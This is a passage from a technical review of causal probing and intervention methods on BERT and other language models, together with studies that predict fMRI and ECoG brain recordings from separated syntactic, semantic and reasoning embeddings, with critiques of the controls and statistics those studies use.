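INLP removed 738 directions to erase grammatical relations, and BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. *LEACE* raised the concern that such large interventions cause collateral damage, and repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a random projection of only 18 dimensions as the control. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, then compared three erasers on the full procedure. Mean projection removes one direction per category, the difference between that category's average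 activation and the average of all the others. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent after each removal, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets:

| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

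For INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions it had identified in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there. But the control was hardly fair. INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations in this replication, and 779 random directions almost certainly cover all 768 dimensions, leaving nothing for the word-prediction step to use. For fine part of speech, 765 random directions leave three dimensions. The failed control therefore shows that INLP removes too many directions to be tested this way, and it provides little evidence about whether grammatical relations matter.

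With the other two erasers, the real removal always did more damage than the random one, but much less than in the original study. Removing grammatical relations lowered the score by 87 points in that study and by only 7 points with LEACE. Nonlinear traces of grammatical relations that LEACE leaves behind may explain part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from other information that INLP destroyed.

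As another check, the researchers in both studies gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. If only the labelled property is missing, accuracy should recover. After INLP removed grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 74% in the original study and 87% in the replication. After mean projection or LEACE, it recovered to nearly 97%. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also use the labels to compensate for other losses, so recovery doesn't prove that only the labelled property was removed.

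### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In the best-controlled replacement experiment on syntax, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) tested whether changing BERT's information about clause boundaries leads it to make verb agreement errors. In "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the missing verb must agree with "skater", but a model that treated the blank as part of the relative clause would make it agree with "officers".

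They first used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside. The same word could appear on both sides, such as "book" in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All the verbs were in the past tense, so the directions could not pick up visible agreement. The researchers' method, AlterRep, splits an activation into its components along these directions, $h^w$, and the rest, $h^N$. To mark a word as inside a relative clause, it computes

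$$h^{+} = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_{w} s_w h^{w}$$

where $s_w$ is 1 if classifier $w$ already places the word inside and −1 if it doesn't. Marking a word as outside uses the opposite signs. The constant $\alpha$, which they set to 4, determines the strength of the edit. For a constructed example with a single direction, let the first coordinate of the activation (−3, 2) be negative for words outside relative clauses. The edit gives (12, 2) for "inside" and (−12, 2) for "outside".

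They applied the edit to the position of the missing verb, one layer at a time, and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". In sentences whose two nouns differ in number, BERT's average probability of error was 8%. Marking the verb as inside the clause increased that probability by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Marking the verb as outside reduced it by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but BERT was usually right already, so there was little room for improvement. Among the sentences BERT had got wrong, the reduction was up to 16 points.

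The edits had little effect in sentences without relative clauses and in sentences whose nouns were all singular or all plural, where grammar predicts no effect. Edits in ten random subspaces did not produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, so they seem to capture something more abstract than a particular word sequence.

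Probes could detect clause boundaries at all 12 layers, but the edits worked as predicted only at layers 5 to 8. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the edits worked at layers 12 to 17. This is good evidence that BERT uses a syntactic component in its middle layers. The effect is modest, however. BERT still mostly favored the right verb, with an error probability of about 22%, perhaps because it had other ways to determine the clause boundary.

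### Scoring an intervention

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how completely an intervention changes the property it targets and how well it preserves other information. For both measurements, they used "validation" probes trained on different data from the probes used for the interventions. They tested subject-verb agreement in BERT, using more than a million sentences from Wikipedia. The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy" in "the boy with the keys") while preserving that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

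For a replacement, completeness is the probability that the validation probe assigns to the intended value, averaged over the test sentences. For the removal of a property with two values, it is

$$1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert$$

where $p$ is the probability of "singular". The score is 1 if the probe can't tell the two values apart and 0 if it is certain of either. The second measure is how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes. Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it differs from the selectivity of a probe, so specificity is a clearer name. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero for an intervention that changes nothing.

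The gradient methods FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack move an activation until a small neural network classifies it differently. RLACE is a linear eraser similar in purpose to INLP. The following scores are for the last layer, with the best settings for each method.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
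| FGSM | nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same classifiers and scores much better. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is the idea of removing a property. Replacing singular with plural corresponds to a real change in the sentence, from "boy" to "boys", but English has no noun without number. The validation probes were therefore tested on a kind of activation that was absent from their training data. The erasure theorems don't guarantee a good score here, because they apply to probes trained after the erasure.

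No method did well at every layer. The nonlinear methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, and most settings of AlterRep at the last layer reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. But the study's specificity score covers only one other property, so we can't tell from a score of 0.72 whether the edit also changed what the sentence means.

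### Interventions without probes

A probe's boundary may differ from the one the model uses. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) use the model's own output instead of a probe. To change singular to plural, they repeatedly adjust the activation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". They report that this method is more reliable than earlier ones on Canby and colleagues' measures. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using the same agreement sentences and CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts built in 2024 to compare causal methods on linguistic tasks.

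This method works well for controlling a model but gives weaker evidence about its internal parts. At the last layer, it adds a multiple of the difference between the output vectors for "is" and "are". That would make "are" more likely even in a model that had no representation of grammatical number. A better test would check whether the edit computed from "is" and "are" also turns "walks" into "walk".

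*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses interchange interventions, which replace a component's value with its value from another text. For example, the researchers run Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace one component at "Paris" with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the component represents the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If it represents only the continent, the same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

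The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For verbs, the attributes include definition, pronunciation and past tense, so the test overlaps with the separation of meaning from form. The score is the average of two rates, namely how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. On entities that the methods had not seen in training, the results included:

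| Component to replace | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 |
| Subspace found with a linear probe | 48.8 |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and spare the rest | 60.1 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50% on Huang and colleagues' average, because they generally use examples that the model already answers correctly, and the other attributes would stay unchanged. The sparse autoencoder and the probe therefore did slightly worse than doing nothing, and the best method did about 10 points better. On the harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use, doing nothing would score zero. The autoencoder was fairly small, with 16,384 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers trained it on 100,000 sentences for each type of entity, so this result doesn't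 show how well sparse autoencoders work in general.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. For cities, changing the country usually changed the language too. The best method worked better in deeper layers, and its best result for countries was at layer 16 of 32. Its subspaces took up only about 4% of the dimensions but could still affect more than one property.

### Evidence from gradients and sentence pairs

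Intervening on many concepts at many stages of training is expensive. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used gradients instead. The gradient $g$ shows how much the error in next-word prediction would change if one nudged the activation slightly in each direction. For the subspace $U$ that a probe uses, they computed the share of the squared gradient that lies inside it:

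$$\pi = \frac{\sum \lVert U^\top g \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert g \rVert^2}$$

A random subspace with $k$ of $d$ dimensions captures, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the predictions' sensitivity to the activations. For example, a random subspace with 16 of 2,048 dimensions would capture about 0.8% on average. If a probe's subspace of the same size captured 3.1%, predictions would be about four times as sensitive to it as to a random subspace. Wang and colleagues took the logarithm of this ratio and subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels.

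The study tested 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts in two Pythia models. In Pythia-1B, predictions were more sensitive to the concept than to the control in 90% of the measurements from training step 64 onwards. Sensitivity reached its first peak before the period when probe accuracy improved fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. These results cover all three kinds of information, which the intervention studies rarely do. But a gradient describes only the effects of very small changes, and it doesn't show which predictions would change or whether they would change in the way the concept requires.

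In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared sentences before and after grammatical changes, such as "The scientist discovered the formula" and "The formula was discovered by the scientist". They averaged each sentence's last-layer activations and subtracted one average from the other. The differences formed separate clusters for different grammatical changes, which shows that the type of change can be read from the activations. To test whether the model uses this information, one could add the average active-to-passive difference to the activations for a new active sentence and check whether the model continues it as a passive.

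### How a successful intervention can mislead

Editing an activation may produce one that the model never produces itself. With $\alpha = 4$, AlterRep makes the component along each direction four times as large, and later layers may respond to the unusual size. Interchange interventions are safer because each component has a value that some real text produces, but the combination can still be new. For example, replacing the continent in Paris's activation with Tokyo's creates an activation for a city in Asia where people speak French.

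Researchers can reduce this problem but not solve it. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for the few directions inside attention heads and feed-forward networks that matter for tasks such as choosing "he" or "she". To switch off a direction in most of these components, they replaced its value with the one from a slightly altered prompt instead of setting it to zero. Specific predictions also help, because an unnatural activation could well cause errors, but it is harder to see why it would cause agreement errors only in sentences with a relative clause and two nouns of different number.

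Replacing a component along a single direction can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose, in a constructed example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second would make the model say "are" if it were positive, but it is 0 for every real sentence. We now replace the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) in a singular sentence with its value from a plural one:

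$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second coordinate is now positive, and the model outputs "are", but this doesn't mean we have found the direction for grammatical number. The model never uses the first coordinate, and the second never varies unless we intervene. We can detect the error by replacing the whole activation with the plural sentence's activation, (1, 0). This has no effect on the output, so the plural sentence's activation can't be the source of the change to "are".

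The objection doesn't apply to every direction that includes an unused coordinate. Suppose instead that plural sentences are at (1, 0.1) and singular ones at (−1, −0.1), and that later layers again use only the second coordinate. The direction from singular to plural still lies mostly along the first coordinate, which those layers don't use. But replacing a singular activation's component along this direction with a plural one's produces exactly the plural activation, so the change of verb reflects what happens in real sentences. A result therefore can't be dismissed just because part of the direction has no effect. Its validity depends on whether the part that does have an effect also varies between real sentences.

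Methods that search for the components to replace can also mislead if the search is too flexible. The subspaces in *RAVEL* are linear, but if we allowed any reversible function from activations to components, we could confirm almost any theory of how the model works. For example, a lookup table could give every sentence's activation a two-part code, with one part for "syntax" and one for "meaning". To exchange the syntax of two sentences, we would join the syntax part of one code to the meaning part of the other, then insert the activation listed under the new code. That is the complete activation of some third sentence, so if the model handles that sentence correctly, the exchange appears to succeed, whatever the model computes internally.

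Requiring the function to be linear rules out such tables, but it may miss parts that the model stores nonlinearly. Testing on new sentences also helps, because a table has no entries for them. Huang and colleagues test on unseen entities and unseen prompts. The objection hardly applies to residual decomposition, because its regressions are linear and researchers fit them without knowing how the model will respond to an intervention.

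### A swap test for syntax residuals

The interventions above use probe directions, category averages, learned subspaces or the model's output. None of them exchanges a residual embedding of the kind that He and colleagues construct. A test in Qwen2.5-14B could do so with these two beginnings:

- **A:** "The farmer that the pilots"
- **B:** "The skater near the officers"

Both contain a singular noun followed by a plural one. In A, the next verb belongs to the relative clause and agrees with "pilots", so "are" is correct. In B, it agrees with "skater", so "is" is correct. At the last token of B, we replace the layer-6 activation with

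$$\tilde h = g_1\big(h_B^{(0)}\big) + E_{s,A}$$

The first term is what the regression predicts from B's layer 0, and the second is A's syntactic embedding. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the syntactic embedding carries structure that the model uses, the output should favor "are", but the model's predictions should still fit a text about skaters and officers. Swapping the two sentences should have the opposite effect.

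The two sentences have to end in different words. If both ended in "officers", the prediction from layer 0 would be the same for both, and we would be inserting A's entire layer-6 activation. The structures also have to differ in something other than the form of a noun. The plural in "pilots" is part of the word itself, so the regression from layer 0 would probably remove it from the syntactic embedding.

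A change of verb is not enough, because we can also write the edited activation as

$$\tilde h = h_A^{(6)} + g_1\big(h_B^{(0)}\big) - g_1\big(h_A^{(0)}\big)$$

If layer 0 explains little of layer 6, the last two terms are small and $\tilde h$ is nearly A's complete activation. The verb could then change even if the decomposition had separated nothing, so a changed verb is evidence of separation only if the meaning of B is also preserved.

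We could measure this by comparing the probabilities of later words that suit skaters with those that suit farmers. We could also insert the syntactic embeddings of "A lawyer can read books" into "An oven can heat food" and "A refrigerator can heat food", token by token. All three sentences have the same structure, so the model should still assign "can heat food" a higher probability after "An oven" than after "A refrigerator". If it doesn't, the embeddings contain more than syntax.

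The simplest control replaces A's embedding with a random vector of the same length:

$$r = \lVert E_{s,A} \rVert \, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

where the coordinates of $u$ are independent random numbers. This control may be too easy to beat, since removing 41 random directions from BERT hardly affected its predictions. A stricter one uses the syntactic embedding of a third sentence with B's structure, such as "The baker behind the lawyers". It is a natural embedding from an unrelated sentence, but it should leave "is" in place. Two further runs would help to interpret the results. Inserting B's own embedding must reproduce the original output exactly, and inserting A's complete activation shows how large an effect is possible at this position.

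| Verb follows A | Meaning follows B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model uses structural information in the embedding, with little content attached. |
| yes | no | The embedding also carries content from A. |
| no | yes | Later layers ignore the embedding or recover B's structure from other tokens. |
| no | no | The edit damages the activation, or it transfers content without structure. |

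The third outcome would be the hardest to interpret because attention after layer 6 can still retrieve "near" from B's earlier tokens, much as later layers of BERT rebuilt part-of-speech information after it was removed. If inserting A's complete activation also had no effect, the position would be unsuitable for the test. One could then exchange the embeddings at every token except the first, where massive activations often occur.

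One could compare the real embedding with the controls using the harmonic mean of the two success rates. If the verb followed A in 70% of the pairs and the meaning followed B in 90%, the score would be 0.79. A random vector that changed 5% of the verbs and preserved 95% of the meanings would score about 0.10.

The same design could test the reasoning embedding at layer 30. In one text a wug is an oven and a dax is a refrigerator, and in the other the meanings are swapped. Both end with "The one that can heat food is the". At the last token of the first text, we would combine the part predicted from its own layer 20 with the reasoning embedding from the second text. If that embedding contains the conclusion, the answer should change from "wug" to "dax". If the answer changes only when we insert the second text's complete layer-30 activation, then the information that determines it was already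 linearly available at layer 20, and the subtraction has removed it from the reasoning embedding.

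## Predicting brain recordings from the separated parts

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the brain processes syntax and meaning in separate regions. Studies of patients with brain damage and experiments with specially constructed sentences suggested that syntax has its own regions. But when people listen to ordinary stories, both seem to involve the same large network. Researchers can't vary the syntax of a natural story while keeping everything else fixed, so they try to separate syntax from meaning afterwards, in the activations a language model produces for the same text.

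Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022) studied the meaning that arises only when words combine. They used ridge regression to subtract the contribution of individual words from a model's contextual activations, then tested how well the remainder predicted brain recordings. *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models* (Oota, Gupta and Toneva, 2022) applied the same method to labelled properties such as tense. He et al. later used a similar subtraction between layers to build their residual embeddings.

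### From activations to brain signals

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a brain recording from activations. People listen to a story, and a language model processes its transcript. For each recorded location $v$ in the brain, the researchers fit

$$\hat{y}_v = w_v \cdot x + b_v$$

where $x$ is the activation (or a part of it) for the current stretch of text. They fit the weights on one portion of the recording and predict the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual signals is often called the brain score.

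The two kinds of recording discussed here differ in coverage and time resolution. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen across the whole brain in small cubes called voxels, but it produces one image every 1.5 to 2 seconds, and its signal lags several seconds behind neural activity. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes inside the skulls of surgical patients. It resolves activity to tens of milliseconds, but only where the electrodes are.

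Variance partitioning measures what one part adds to the others:

$$\Delta R^2(S) = R^2_{\text{all parts}} - R^2_{\text{all parts except } S}$$

Suppose a syntactic part alone explains 8% of a signal's variance, a semantic part alone explains 10%, and the two together explain 12%. The syntactic part then uniquely explains 2%, the semantic part uniquely explains 4%, and the remaining 6% is shared. Adding the two separate scores would count the shared 6% twice.

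A high brain score shows that a component of the activations varies with the brain recording, but the component may still mix several kinds of information. If a "syntactic" component also encodes how far the story has progressed, and the listener's attention drifts over time, the component can predict the recording even if its syntactic information contributes nothing. The score also can't show that the transformer uses the component, because an encoding model, like a probe, is fitted to the activations without changing the transformer's computation.

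### Removing six properties from BERT

Oota and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to one story of 8,267 words, with 2,226 images per person. They labelled the words of the story with six properties, predicted BERT's activations from each label and subtracted the prediction. Probe accuracy at layer 6 changed as follows:

| Property | Their category | Classes | Before | After |
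|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 3 | 70.38% | 44.37% |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 3 | 79.02% | 41.89% |
| Top-level phrases | syntactic | 2 | 80.23% | 43.47% |
| Tense | semantic | 2 | 87.17% | 44.44% |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 2 | 94.98% | 55.08% |
| Number of the object | semantic | 2 | 94.50% | 54.17% |

Removing any of these properties significantly lowered the brain score at every layer. Results were similar with GPT-2 and with INLP as the removal method. Removing all six properties still left a substantial brain score, so they explain only part of the match between BERT and the brain.

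The removal may be incomplete for the properties with three classes. The regression received each label as a single number, and a regression on one number generally can't make the average activations of three classes equal. This would leave some information about tree depth in the residual. The researchers point out that the subtraction also removes too much, because it takes out anything that correlates with the property in this story.

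As a control, they removed a meaningless property defined by random labels, which did not significantly affect the brain score. This control is weak because each word received its own random label, whereas most of the real labels are the same for every word in a sentence. A regression of 8,267 activations on random numbers explains almost none of their variance, and what it does explain mostly averages out when several words fall into one fMRI image. The control therefore can't rule out that subtracting any slowly changing signal would lower the score. A fairer comparison would give each sentence one random label, or remove random directions with the same variance, as Barenholtz did for geography.

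Oota and colleagues also investigated why BERT's middle layers predict brain recordings best. They correlated the drop in probe accuracy with the drop in brain score across layers. The correlation was 0.45 for top-level phrases and 0.44 for tree depth, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four properties, and they concluded that syntax contributes most to the pattern. That conclusion depends on small differences between layers, because the drop in tree-depth accuracy ranges only from 30 to 38 points over the 12 layers.

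### Four parts and a podcast

He and colleagues used ECoG recordings from nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast. They analyzed 1,268 of the dataset's 1,330 electrodes. For each word, they used its embedding to predict the signal at 31-millisecond steps, from two seconds before the word's onset to two seconds after. They added word onsets and syllable rate to each regression and subtracted what these could explain alone.

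| Embedding | Responsive electrodes | Electrodes where it did best | Highest average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 93 | 42 | just after word onset |
| Syntactic | 266 | 166 | slightly before onset |
| Meaning | 290 | 161 | after onset |
| Reasoning | 244 | 128 | about 362 ms after onset |

Among responsive electrodes, the lexical and syntactic embeddings had significantly higher correlations than the other two. He and colleagues conclude that shallow features dominate predictions of brain activity made from the full activations, and hide the contribution of deeper features. They interpret the late peak of the reasoning embedding as a sign that the brain makes inferences after it has recognised the word.

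The average correlations are hard to compare because each embedding's average is taken over its own set of electrodes. Suppose embedding A predicts two electrodes with a correlation of 0.3. Embedding B predicts the same two equally well, and eight more with a correlation of 0.1. B's average is then 0.14, less than half of A's. In the table, meaning has the most electrodes and lexical information the fewest. Comparing all four embeddings on one fixed set of electrodes would avoid the problem.

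Syntax and meaning share 143 responsive electrodes, compared with about 61 expected if the two sets were independent. This overlap is evidence against the idea that syntax and meaning have separate places in the brain, at least at the resolution of these electrodes. It is still compatible with the separation of the embeddings, since one patch of cortex can respond to two unrelated properties.

The paper also claims that the reasoning embedding explains neural activity that the other linguistic features don't. But the researchers fitted a separate encoding model for each embedding, so this claim depends on the argument that the embeddings are uncorrelated, which has the gaps described earlier. Variance partitioning would test the claim directly by fitting all four embeddings together and then refitting without the reasoning embedding.

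### Which electrodes count as responsive

To decide whether an electrode responds to an embedding, He and colleagues shuffled the embedding's rows 500 times, so that words received the embeddings of other words. Each time, they refitted the regression and noted the highest correlation over all time steps. They counted an electrode as responsive if its highest correlation with the unshuffled embedding was more than 3.95 standard deviations above the average from the shuffled runs. If the shuffled values are normally distributed, this threshold gives a 5% chance of at least one false positive among the 1,268 electrodes.

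Shuffling is a problem because it removes the similarity between neighbouring words. Brain signals change gradually, and so does an activation that reflects the last 50 tokens. Two unrelated signals that both change slowly will often correlate by chance, and shuffling one of them removes most of these chance correlations from the comparison.

A constructed example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Let a feature and a brain signal have nothing to do with each other, but let each have a correlation of 0.9 between one word and the next, fading exponentially with distance. Compared with shuffled data, the chance correlations between them have a standard deviation that is larger by a factor of about

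$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.9 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9}} \approx 3.1$$

A result 3.95 shuffled standard deviations above the average is then only 1.3 true standard deviations above it, which happens by chance about 10% of the time. If neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.3 and the problem is much smaller. We don't know where the real electrodes and embeddings fall in this range.

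The effect may also differ between the embeddings. The lexical embedding changes abruptly with every word, while the deeper ones contain context that carries over from word to word. The shuffling test would then be easier to pass for meaning and reasoning, so more electrodes with weak correlations would be included, lowering the average correlations for these embeddings. He and colleagues observed this pattern. Shifting the whole embedding sequence by a few minutes relative to the recording would be a better null because it keeps both signals smooth while breaking the connection between them.

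Another result suggests that the selection of electrodes is noisy. Only around 180 electrodes could be predicted from both the full activations and a given residual embedding. So between a quarter and two fifths of the electrodes for syntax, meaning and reasoning could not be predicted from the full activations, even though those should contain the same information. Subtraction can make a weak signal easier for a ridge regression to find, but some of these electrodes may have been close to the threshold.

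### Is the late signal reasoning?

The patients listened to a podcast and had no reasoning task. The reasoning embedding probably contains some next-word prediction. English speakers typically say two or three words per second, so the next word often starts 300 to 500 milliseconds after the current one. The embedding could therefore correlate with the brain's response to hearing the next word, and this correlation would peak late even if the patients did no reasoning. Adding the next word's static embedding to the regression would show how much of the peak at 362 milliseconds remains.

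He et al. suggest that the early syntactic peak reflects the brain predicting upcoming syntax, but this peak has a similar alternative explanation. The syntactic embedding can also contain the identity of the previous word, and the listener's brain is still responding to that word when the next one begins.

In visual cortex, the electrodes that responded to the reasoning embedding had higher correlations than those that responded to the other embeddings. The researchers suggest that listeners may form mental images. For this comparison by region, they describe selecting electrodes differently, by significance at the 5% level. Without a correction for the number of electrodes, about 63 of 1,268 would pass this test by chance.

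Low-level features of the stimulus could also explain successful predictions. In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023) studied six people who read and listened to the same stories. Text-based models predicted activity in both early visual and early auditory regions, but low-level features, such as the number of letters and words in each two-second image, entirely explained these predictions. Removing the same features made little difference in later language regions. The word and syllable covariates in the podcast study should reduce this problem, though they don't cover every low-level feature.

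We could test whether the embedding labeled "reasoning" actually reflects reasoning by comparing passages of the podcast. If it does, its advantage over the other three should grow where a listener has to draw a conclusion, for example where the speaker implies who did something without saying so, and shrink in passages that merely list events. The electrodes are not ideal for this test because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, they cover too little of the frontal regions important for reasoning.

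### Other ways of separating the parts

*Back to the Feature*, another study of ECoG recordings, objects that a single brain score hides which dimensions of an activation are responsible for it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, break the score down with sparse autoencoders. They trained these on GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4 put each learned feature into a category after seeing the 20 tokens that activate it most. Two annotators checked 500 features per layer. The researchers then predicted fMRI recordings of eight people who had listened to 27 stories. For layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, they report:

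| Features | $R^2$ alone | Unique $R^2$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 | 52% |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 | 12% |
| Related to the model's uncertainty about the next word | 0.008 | 0.006 | 7% |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1% |
| Shared between categories | – | 0.026 | 28% |
| All | 0.092 | – | 100% |

Of all the features, 41% were semantic, 22% syntactic and 11% lexical. To test whether their larger number explains the semantic features' advantage, Guo and colleagues selected random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones. The random features reached a correlation of 0.213 and the semantic features 0.285, so the number and variance of the features explain a good deal of the score but not all of it.

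The researchers also used earlier neuroscience to predict which brain regions should respond to which kinds of meaning, such as emotions or places. They predicted a response for 10 of the 25 combinations of region and meaning. Seven combinations turned out to be significant, and six of these were among the 10. This is better evidence than the total score that the features match their names, because mislabelled features would be unlikely to fit the predictions this well.

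The reported drop of 0.14 in $r^2$ after removing the semantic features needs explaining, because the total was only 0.092 and a squared correlation can't fall below zero. An $R^2$ can be negative if one applies a regression to altered activations without refitting it. But a model fitted only to the other features reached a correlation of 0.189, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.057 in $r^2$.

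Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, withheld information during training instead of subtracting it afterward. They trained GPT-2 and GloVe, which learns static embeddings, on three versions of a collection of novels. One had the full text, one only the content words, and one only grammatical information such as parts of speech. A model trained without content words can't encode their meanings, even nonlinearly, so this method doesn't depend on a linear eraser.

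The separation was imperfect. Chance accuracy was 16% for both syntactic and semantic categories. Probes on the models trained on content words identified syntactic categories with 45% accuracy, partly because words like "dogs" are recognizably plural. Probes on the models trained on grammar identified semantic categories with about 25% accuracy. Dropping function words also removes some meaning, since a model without "and" and "or" can't distinguish "A and B" from "A or B".

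Pasquiou and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 51 people who had listened to *The Little Prince*. They found that both kinds of embedding predict activity in a wide, mostly shared network, which agrees with what Caucheteux and colleagues found by averaging sentences. But the voxels that each kind predicts best differ, especially in the left hemisphere. For GPT-2, of the left-hemisphere voxels that were in the top 10% for syntax or for meaning, 20% were in the top 10% for both. In the right hemisphere, the overlap was 60%.

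In variance partitioning, the unique contribution of meaning was still widespread, while that of syntax shrank to parts of the temporal and frontal lobes. Embeddings from GPT-2 trained on the full text also predicted activity in most of the brain better than the syntactic and semantic embeddings combined. GloVe, which ignores context, showed no such gain. Some of the information that helps predict brain activity therefore seems to arise only when a model can combine syntax and meaning, although the loss of "and" and "or" may account for part of the gain.

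### The same fact in different categories

Fodor and Wehbe (2026), in *Decomposing the neural correlates of language*, analysed fMRI recordings of three people who each listened to 80 stories, about 20 hours in total. They attribute about 60% of the explained variance to lexical and word-sense features, 30% to syntactic and semantic-role features, and 10% to the wider context of the story. Guo and colleagues find that semantic features contribute the most and lexical features contribute nothing.

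Much of this conflict disappears once we check where each study puts the same fact:

| Study | That a dog is an animal | That "dogs" is plural | Who did what to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | lexical | lexical, as far as the token shows it | syntactic or later |
| Guo and colleagues | semantic | syntactic or lexical | syntactic or semantic |
| Pasquiou and colleagues | semantic | syntactic, and partly semantic | needs both |
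| Fodor and Wehbe | lexical | probably syntactic | syntactic and semantic-role |

Guo and colleagues call a feature lexical if it responds to the surface form of a word, such as the endings "-ment" and "-ness", and semantic if it responds to "dog", "house" and "car". In the podcast study, the static embedding counts as lexical, even though static embeddings contain a lot of information about what words mean. So a brain region that responds to the meanings of single words would count as evidence for lexical information in the podcast study, but for semantic information under Guo and colleagues' definitions.

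Guo and colleagues report that ratings of single words, such as how concrete or pleasant they are, predict brain recordings much less well than the semantic features do, with a correlation of 0.194 instead of 0.285. They conclude that context matters. But four ratings describe a word's meaning only crudely, and a fairer baseline would use static embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

The percentages also depend on how each study counts shared variance. Guo and colleagues list 28% as shared. Fodor and Wehbe's three shares add up to 100%, so any overlap must be included in them. Words, syntax and story context surely overlap, so we can't compare 30% for syntax in one study with 12% in another unless both count the overlap the same way.

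### Predicting the brain without understanding language

All these studies assume that brain scores mostly measure language, which two papers question. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reports that sentence length, sentence position and static word embeddings largely explain how well language models predict brain recordings on one dataset. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues examined many models, methods and datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). On those datasets, position and word rate predicted the recordings about as well as trained language models did, and fully explained the scores of untrained ones.

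They also found that a common way of splitting the data had produced influential but spurious results. If a researcher shuffles all the time points before splitting them into training and test sets, a test point at 12 seconds may lie between training points at 10 and 14 seconds. Because brain signals change slowly, a regression can estimate the signal at 12 seconds from its neighbours as long as the features reveal the time. A reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025) notes that this problem applies to almost any data recorded over time, including language. Guo and colleagues avoid it by testing on complete stories that they left out of the training data.

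Position is a particular concern because the residual embeddings may still encode it. Adding each word's position in the sentence and in the podcast to the encoding model, alongside word rate, would show how much of each embedding's brain score depends on position. Decomposing an untrained model, as suggested earlier for probing, would also help. If its residuals predicted activity at the same electrodes, the original scores would be weak evidence about syntax or reasoning.

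Brain scores may still be informative despite these critiques. Hadidi and colleagues say that many studies avoid the problems. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and brains remain after dimensionality reduction and occur only for models trained on human language. Word rate and position alone would not produce that difference between models.

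### Rich layers or linguistic parts

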